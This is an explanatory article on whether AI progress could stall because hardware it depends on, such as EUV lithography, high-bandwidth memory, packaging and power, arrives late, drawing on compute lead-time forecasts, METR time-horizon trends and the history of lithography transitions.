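# Could AI progress stall because the technologies it depends on arrive late?

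## What a capability plateau is and how a late technology could cause one

A capability plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period of years in which the best systems improve far more slowly than before, at a level below what forecasters expected. Some proposed causes lie in the research itself, such as larger training runs bringing smaller gains. Others are financial, since investors may stop paying. Another is a delay in the physical technologies that AI depends on. AI models run on specialised chips in large data centres, and those chips depend on lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon), fast memory, packaging plants, network links and electric power. Different companies supply these on different schedules, and any of them can arrive years later than planned.

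### Three situations that people call a plateau

In a slowdown, the best models keep improving but at a lower rate, while in a near-halt they hardly change for years. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate group for a stop. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), does distinguish a slowdown from a near-halt.

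The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the OECD scenarios and gives a historical parallel for each. For the near-halt, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For the slowdown, it is the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as easy discoveries with existing methods became scarce. Neither is a case of one technology arriving late, but the OECD scenarios do include shortages of hardware and energy among their causes, along with weaker returns from training, falling investment and a lack of new algorithms. A plateau caused by a missing technology can end when that technology arrives, so its length depends on engineering and investment outside AI.

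Some people also speak of a plateau when strong models exist but are too scarce or too expensive for wide use. Developers use the same machines to serve customers and train new models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, schedules its training around the hours of peak demand. In a severe enough shortage, the public might see little change for a year while a developer's internal models improved substantially. That would not be a capability plateau in the strict sense, because the developer would already have the stronger capabilities and could use them for good or ill. It could become one if serving paying customers left too little computing power for research.

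### The arithmetic of complements

A complement is a technology that another technology needs to reach its full performance. Memory is a complement to a processor, because the processor sits idle part of the time if numbers reach it more slowly than it can multiply them. A bottleneck is the input that currently limits the whole system, so improving the others helps little. Every AI chip has many complements, but usually only one or two are bottlenecks at a time.

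Suppose each finished chip needs one processor and one set of memory stacks. A factory with 100 processors and 60 sets of memory can ship 60 chips, and doubling its processors to 200 would not change that. Output equals the smaller of the two supplies, so the input that arrives late limits production.

Most pairs of inputs are less rigid than that. A laboratory short of chips can pay programmers to get more out of the ones it has. Economists describe the in-between cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another:

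Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)S^r]^(1/r)

Here H is hardware, S is software, and Y is their combined output. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much hardware counts, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When it is 0, the formula becomes the minimum rule of the chip factory.

Now let a be 0.5, hold hardware at 1, and raise software from 1 to 10. Output starts at 1 in every case.

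| Elasticity | r | Output after software rises tenfold | Ceiling, however far software rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/S). With H at 1 and S at 10, output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As software improves further, 0.5/S approaches zero and output approaches a limit of 1/0.5 = 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(H × S), which is about 3.2 here, and output has no upper limit as software improves.

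The row for 0.8 shows that knowing hardware and software are complements isn't enough to tell how much a chip delay would hurt. They are complements at both 0.5 and 0.8, but the ceiling on output rises from 2 to 16. Even reaching 8 in the 0.8 case would require software to improve about 780-fold.

The formula also gives the increase in output when the late input arrives. If hardware rises to 10 while software is already at 10, output rises to 10 in every row. That is an increase from 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and from 1 at an elasticity of 0, so the plateau ends more abruptly when the bottleneck was tighter. Writers on AI call this stored-up progress an overhang.

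The effect of a ceiling on Y depends on what Y stands for. If Y is capability itself, a ceiling means a near-halt. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses Y for research effort, which is produced from research compute and cognitive labour and in turn improves algorithms. A laboratory whose research effort has hit a ceiling still improves its algorithms each year, but by a shrinking percentage if ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes. On this reading, the same hardware shortage slows progress and rules out an explosion, but does not stop progress.

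Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti call inputs with an elasticity below 1 "weak links". In their model, automation speeds up growth so gradually that by 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been. The slow input in the model is human labour, so the result does not show whether hardware could hold back AI in the same way.

### Chips and compute

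Chipmakers print circuits by a process much like developing a photograph, as VerWey explains in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Light carries a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, which react where the light falls. The factory repeats this dozens of times to complete a circuit. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be, so the industry moved from visible light to deep ultraviolet and then to extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine directs it with mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and the first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. Chipmakers without an EUV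 machine can still make chips, but not the best ones.

Once printed, a processor still needs other parts to become a working AI system. One is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Processors and memory require such different manufacturing that they cannot share one piece of silicon, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), so a packaging plant joins them on a base layer called an interposer. The processors must then be linked to one another. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells a rack that connects 72 of its processors. The rack needs liquid cooling because it gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as four household furnaces. The data centre must also supply it with that much electricity.

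AI chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. More wafers alone would therefore have yielded few extra AI chips. One bottleneck can also result from another. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for the EUV machines that the memory maker SK Hynix needs to expand.

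The finished chips supply compute, the number of arithmetic operations available for training, running or experimenting with AI models. Only a small part of it goes to the final training run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to final training runs. The shares for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. These figures exclude the compute used to serve customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. A chip shortage would therefore limit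 the search for better algorithms as well as the size of the next model. The leading developers could outbid others for some compute, since the five with the most probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so researchers use a measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For algorithms, Bengio and colleagues cite a central estimate of threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Very roughly, effective compute is therefore growing nearly eightfold a year, and that would drop to threefold if computing capacity stopped growing. But this calculation assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on adding hardware. If researchers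 need more and more experiments to improve algorithms, that progress would also fall below threefold a year without more chips.

### The level of AI in December 2026

The strongest public models now work as agents, planning and carrying out tasks with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at 50% success on tasks of just over two hours, and said AI could not do projects of several days or mathematics that calls for new insight. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution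 to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

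An intermediate level is now much higher than it would have been a year ago. In the OECD's near-halt scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but they make frequent mistakes and rely on detailed prompts and human review. A plateau that began now would be above that level. It would still fall short of the OECD's most advanced scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks generally, pursues broad strategic goals on its own and learns new skills on the job. The range between those two scenarios is wide, and living with a plateau near the top would be very different from living with one near the bottom.

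### Three views of a hardware delay

Some people think AI has advanced because compute has grown, so capability will grow more slowly when compute does. New supply takes years to build (Bengio and colleagues give three to five years for a chip plant alone), and money cannot shorten the wait by much. Others expect workarounds to make up for the shortfall. Engineers have often gotten more out of older machines when new ones were late, and a large enough buyer can outbid other users for scarce parts. A third group thinks better algorithms can sustain progress on existing chips, especially now that AI systems do part of the research.

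Earlier computing trends are evidence in the dispute between the first two camps. A hardware plateau has a precedent if those trends stopped or slowed when a key machine came late, and the case for workarounds is stronger if they continued. The record could still mislead, because the substitutes that worked then may not exist for what is scarce now, whether memory, packaging or power. The case for algorithms depends instead on how much new hardware it takes to discover a better algorithm and confirm that it works at full scale.

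## The case that AI will slow as compute gets harder to add

People who expect AI progress to slow as compute growth slows argue that larger amounts of compute take longer to add, and that better algorithms can't fill the gap because researchers need compute to find them. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI make the first argument in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), model how algorithmic progress depends on compute with a formula and estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay future AI systems.

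### Longer waits for larger amounts

A lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. Edelman and Ho estimate lead times for each size of investment by working out what a laboratory would have to rent, buy or build.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
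| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies can supply hundreds or a few thousand chips within days. A laboratory that wants tens of thousands usually buys them and waits months for delivery, and one that wants hundreds of thousands often needs a new building. A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, although the AI company xAI built Colossus in 122 days. Sites that draw more than a gigawatt can take longer. Meta's Hyperion has a lead time of four to five years, but Edelman and Ho use a shorter lead time for such sites because builders can finish them in phases.

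Beyond that scale, the world's chip factories have to grow as well. An existing factory can expand by adding machines, mostly from ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. Installing them and getting them to produce good chips brings the total to about two years. A new factory takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, and permits and preparation can add more. A late lithography machine would delay both kinds of expansion.

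Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. They base this on lead time rising from about zero at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, a range of four tenfold steps. The yearly figure is an average, and the step from upgrading a factory to building one adds two to three years by itself. They are also not entirely consistent, since near the end of the post they say lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold step, which implies a starting estimate of eight months rather than a year.

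Edelman and Ho's main forecast is about OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect the cluster around 2035. A simple reading of their rule would give a delay of less than two years, because the rule adds a year for each tenfold increase and going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 of them. They get five years by letting the longer waits accumulate as the cluster grows, but they don't give the formula, so their argument supports a delay better than it supports the 2035 date.

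### Why a longer wait would slow growth

Growth in compute slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors hold back the next order until they see what the last one earned. A long but constant lead time only delays growth. If a laboratory ordered twice as much compute every year and every order took three years to arrive, its compute would still double every year, three years late.

Edelman and Ho expect both. A thousandfold expansion would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors would rather fund a tenfold expansion, see how the products sell, and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

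If investors wait for each tenfold step to finish before paying for the next, lead times of two or three years would barely slow growth, because a step already takes about 2.9 years at 2.2-fold growth a year. A lead time of 4.5 years would hold growth to about 1.7-fold a year. In this simplified case, the slowdown begins when laboratories need whole new factories, and they could delay the slowdown by paying for those factories before the earlier results come in. Some buyers seem willing to take that risk, given the reported offers to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

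Edelman and Ho list other ways to shorten the wait. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and benchmarks that predict earnings better would let investors commit sooner. A government could also pay for speed, as in a wartime programme. But they doubt that all this would prevent a slowdown.

Their forecast covers a laboratory's whole stock of compute, so the largest training runs could avoid the slowdown for a while. Edelman and Ho think laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. That share has room to grow, since final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But a laboratory that did this would have less compute left for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

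Spending in 2026 shows no clear sign of the slowdown so far. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, or nearly $18 billion a year, compared with the roughly $13 billion a year that OpenAI was spending in mid-2025. World AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, though part of that comes from better chips rather than more money. Both figures are weak tests of the forecast, because many of the data centres that opened in 2026 were already under way when Edelman and Ho wrote, and the longest lead times they describe apply to investments more than ten times larger than Anthropic's yearly bill.

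### METR's time horizon

To estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect AI, Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

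METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

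Results vary a lot around this average. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

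Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. They come with the kind of full instructions a freelancer new to the project might get. METR warns that agents do worse on messier work, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace an employee for a day.

### From compute growth to capability growth

Whitfill and colleagues start with training. If C is the compute used to train a model, A is the gain from better algorithms and T is the time horizon, then

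T = F(A × C)

Here A × C is effective compute, and F is a function that turns it into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve through research, which uses experimental compute, E:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

The constant k sets the scale. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. The formula has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments limits progress, whether people or AI systems do the thinking.

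For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ. This gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows faster or slower than this balance requires, algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down until it matches that growth. At the rate compute has been growing, this adjustment takes months.

The last step is to suppose that F is a power law, which means that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The horizon then grows at a constant fraction, γ, of the rate at which effective compute grows. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g,

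growth rate of T = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so if compute growth halves, compute and the time horizon both take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the constant in front of g is about 0.89, which would mean time horizons grow almost as fast as compute. In OpenAI's records for 2018 to 2025, compute and time horizon did rise at nearly the same rate.

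The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Whitfill and colleagues infer the power law from the constant growth rates of compute and time horizons, but any two quantities that grow at constant rates will fit a power law. If OpenAI's staff or office space had also grown steadily, the same method would have linked it to time horizons. They partly address this by adding human researchers to the formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and experimental compute. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, if the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

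If computing capacity stopped growing, algorithmic progress in this model would slow too, at a rate that depends on the exponents. Suppose for simplicity that λ and β are both 1, and that algorithms start out improving 3.5-fold a year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate (with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold). If all compute then stopped growing, algorithms would improve about 2.3-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third. The time horizon would double once over those three years, compared with about five times every three years between 2019 and 2025. Capability would come close to a plateau even though algorithms kept improving.

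### A test on two families of models

To separate the effect of compute from that of everything else that grew over the same years, Whitfill and colleagues looked at models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. If F is a power law, each family's points should lie on a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the two lines should have the same slope.

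They mostly do. For Qwen, Whitfill and colleagues estimated time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

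The lines flattened at the top, where the largest models had shorter time horizons than the slope predicted. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to get the same result. This raised the R-squared to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

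They don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two model families. Both date from 2024, before the most recent gains. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A slope from models that differ mainly in size may not apply to models trained this way.

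If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress more. Each further gain would need more compute than the last, so more of the progress toward a given level would have to come during the years of slow growth. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

### How late future systems would be

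Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

Agents would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would complete them with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because agents need to improve more, so more of the improvement would happen after compute growth has slowed.

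In this forecast, a company's budget causes the slowdown, but the formula applies equally to a shortage of machines. If a new generation of chips arrived late, each dollar would also buy less computing power than Whitfill and colleagues assume, and the delays would grow.

For AI agents to go from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, or from two working days to about a month, their time horizon has to double 3.4 times. At the 2019–2025 rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about 24 months. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take 14 months and the whole change would take about 47 months, nearly two years longer. For progress to nearly stop, compute growth would have to fall much further.

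### Time horizons in 2026

The seven-month doubling time is already out of date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The pace in 2026 looks faster again. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative.

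METR published its latest results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

| METR's measurement | Model | Time horizon |
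|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the first and last rows are about 4.1 doublings and a little over 15 months apart. That is about one doubling every 3.7 months, close to the reported figure. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the agreement is only rough.

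The longest horizons are also the least certain. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates.

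The growth rate of time horizons is less uncertain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

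Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, so models passed through that range easily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This undermines the claim that a single power law holds from 2019 to 2025. The finding can't explain the speed-up of 2026, because the best models were already well above 30 minutes.

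Going from 40-hour tasks to one-month (167-hour) tasks takes about 2.1 doublings, so at the faster pace of 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027. If compute growth halved immediately and horizons slowed in proportion, they would get there in early 2028. If the November figure were also too high by a factor of 2.3, the date would be late 2028, still earlier than the 2029 that Whitfill and colleagues expected with no slowdown. In the example of 16-hour and 167-hour tasks, going from one to the other would take 24 months at half the current pace, the same as on the old trend at full speed.

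Longer horizons on METR's tasks may not mean equal progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those real-world horizons at about 16 minutes and nine minutes. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real-world horizons would trail METR's by about 18 months if both grew at METR's present pace. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October. This is a good reason to doubt that AI able to complete one-month tasks on METR's suite could complete one-month projects in an office. It adds little support to the argument about compute, because nothing suggests that OpenAI's compute stopped growing in those months.

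The proportional formula does not easily explain the speed-up itself. If time horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, the formula, with the constants above, implies that compute growth rose from nearly fourfold a year to more than 13-fold. World computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A leading laboratory can increase its compute faster than the world does, but it is hard to see how the leaders could have sustained that rate.

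Someone who holds the compute view could reply that laboratories moved a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning. This speeds up progress only temporarily, because the share can't exceed 100%. The pace would then fall back towards the growth rate of compute, perhaps just as lead times got longer.

Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up research, a possibility the formula excludes because it omits labour. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until a software feedback loop begins, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce better AI systems without needing more hardware. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

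METR's November tests offer some support for leaving the loop out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models that can't choose worthwhile experiments still need people to choose them, and may waste scarce compute on bad ones. But models are improving at this too. A year ago every model was clearly below METR's bar on the design task, according to Faisal, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it.

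## The case that workarounds cover for late technologies

People who trust in workarounds expect chips to keep improving roughly on schedule even when a new lithography machine is late, because they think engineers can get most of the missing performance out of older machines. The industry's history offers many chances to test this, since new lithography machines have repeatedly come into wide use years later than chipmakers planned.

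In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) asked why some new technologies replace old ones within two years while others take a decade or fail. They studied ten generations of lithography machines, which went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Lithography suited the question because the ten launches were alike in that each new machine could print finer patterns than the generation that led the market, and customers knew about it and wanted finer patterns. Even so, three of the ten never came to lead the market.

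### Performance as developed and as used

The maker of a lithography machine builds in the light source and the lens. The chipmaker adds the mask and the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Adner and Kapoor call the machine's own capability its "performance as developed". They call the performance the chipmaker gets from it with the available masks and resists its "performance as used". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kapoor compared one new machine to an excellent camera for which photographers can buy only poor film. They have little reason to switch to the new camera until better film comes out.

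A technology can therefore be late even though it is already on sale. How long users wait depends on how much its complements still have to improve, which Adner and Kapoor call the emergence challenge. How much users lose by waiting depends on how far engineers can still improve the old technology, which is the extension opportunity.

Adner and Kapoor distinguish four regimes by whether the new technology's complements are ready and whether the old technology can still improve. If the complements are ready and the old technology is near its limit, the new one should take over quickly. If the complements are ready but the old technology still has room to improve, the two should share the market for years. Change should be slowest when the complements are late and the old technology can still improve, because customers lose little by staying with it. If the complements are late and the old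 technology has no room to improve, Adner and Kapoor expect customers to stay only for lack of anything better, and to switch quickly once the complements arrive.

### Ten generations of machines

To test this, Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 experts, most of whom had worked with the industry for more than 20 years. They also counted articles in the trade journal *Solid State Technology* about mask and resist problems for each generation, and rated the emergence challenge as high for any generation with more than the average of 4.6. They rated the old technology by comparing its finest resolution in the year its rival went on sale with the finest it reached afterwards. They used sales data from VLSI Research, a research firm, to measure the time from a new machine's first sale to the year its market share passed the old one's.

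| Mask and resist problems of the new machine | Room left in the old one | Regime | Transitions (years until the new machine led) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | contact to proximity (2), proximity to projection (2), projection to G-line (5), 193 nm to 193 nm immersion (4) |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | G-line to I-line (7) |
| High | Low | Resilience illusion | projection to electron beam (never), projection to X-ray (never) |
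| High | High | Robust resilience | I-line to 248 nm (11), 248 nm to 193 nm (11), 193 nm to 157 nm (never) |

The early names describe how the pattern reaches the wafer. G-line and I-line are two wavelengths of light from a mercury lamp, and the later names give the wavelength in nanometres (nm).

The new machine took the lead after about three years on average where both ratings were low, but after 11 years or not at all where both were high. The I-line machine shows why both ratings matter. It could use nearly the same masks and resists as the G-line machine, but took seven years to overtake it because manufacturers kept improving G-line lenses for six years after the I-line launch.

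Weak demand does not explain the long waits. Makers of processors and memory chips gain most from finer patterns, and they accounted for a steady 60% to 75% of the industry's capital spending from 1981 to 1998. Buyers also kept paying for resolution, which alone explained 88% of the variation in machine prices.

### The resolution formula

A short formula gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

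resolution = k1 × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The factor k1 depends mainly on the masks and resists, and a lower value means finer features. Chipmakers usually have to buy a new generation of machine to get a shorter wavelength, but they can improve the aperture and k1 without changing the wavelength.

The focus error that the process can tolerate shrinks with the square of the aperture, so doubling the aperture halves the feature size but cuts the tolerance to a quarter. Larger lenses are also harder to design and make.

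Engineers have lowered k1 in several ways. A phase-shift mask delays some of the light so that waves from neighbouring openings cancel where they overlap, which sharpens the edges of the pattern. Optical proximity correction distorts the pattern on the mask so that it prints correctly on the wafer. Better resists leave a cleaner boundary between exposed and unexposed areas. Machine makers also improved the contrast by sending light onto the mask at an angle.

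The three terms combine by multiplication and division, so lowering k1 by a quarter shrinks the smallest printable feature exactly as much as shortening the wavelength by a quarter. The two therefore have an elasticity of substitution of 1 until k1 reaches its lower limit, which Levinson (2003) put at 0.25. Once k1 is at that limit and the lens is as large as its makers can manage, the old machine can't print finer features in a single exposure, and chipmakers need something new.

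### The 248 nm machines

The first machines to use 248 nm light went on sale in 1988. The previous generation used 365 nm, and the change affected nearly every part of the process. Mercury lamps were too weak at the new wavelength, so the machines needed lasers. Ordinary lens glass absorbed too much of the light, so lens makers turned to fused silica. Mask makers had to switch from soda-lime glass to quartz.

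The resist was the hardest part. It had to be sensitive enough to react to the little energy it received, but the reaction could not spread to neighbouring molecules. Adner and Kapoor tracked work on the resist by counting papers at the industry's yearly lithography conference. The first appeared in 1984, and the number peaked in 1994, six years after the machines went on sale. Sales took off as the number of papers fell, which suggests that chipmakers had been waiting for the resist.

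Chipmakers had a good alternative while they waited for new lithography machines. Phase-shift masks improved the resolution of I-line machines from 500 nm to 350 nm. This also raised the standard the new machines had to beat, and they took eleven years to lead the market.

By the late 1990s, the 248 nm machine was itself a substitute for a late successor. In its 1991 roadmap, a shared schedule of technical targets, the industry had planned for these machines to reach their limit of 250 nm by 1996, when 193 nm machines would take over. The 193 nm machines went on sale that year, but their resists weren't ready. In 1997 the industry revised the planned limit of the 248 nm machines to 150 nm by 1999. In 1999 it revised the limit again, to 130 nm by 2001. With these revisions, companies agreed to shift research from 193 nm to 248 nm. The 248 nm machines reached 130 nm in 2001.

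When features are about half as wide, nearly four times as many fit into the same area, so this was a large gain for a machine that should have been near its end. With the wavelength fixed, k1 divided by the aperture had to fall from 1.01 to 0.52. For example, if the aperture rose from 0.5 to 0.7, k1 would have to fall from 0.50 to 0.37, still well above the limit of 0.25.

By the same arithmetic, a 193 nm machine with the same aperture and k1 would have printed 101 nm features instead of 130 nm ones. The workaround kept the industry on schedule, but without the delay, 193 nm machines with good resists could have put it ahead.

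### The 157 nm machines

The industry expected its next wavelength, 157 nm, to enter production in 2007 for the 45 nm node (a generation of chipmaking processes). Intel, one of the technology's original backers, dropped 157 nm in May 2003. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, explained in *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) that the machines, the masks and the films that protect the masks would all be late.

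The main problem was the lens material, calcium fluoride. The crystal splits light into two rays that travel at different speeds, which blurs the image. Engineers had expected a stress-free crystal to solve this, but the effect turned out to be a property of the material itself. They could correct it by combining crystals in two orientations, but growing and preparing lens-quality material took about three months, so the discovery set development back by six to 12 months.

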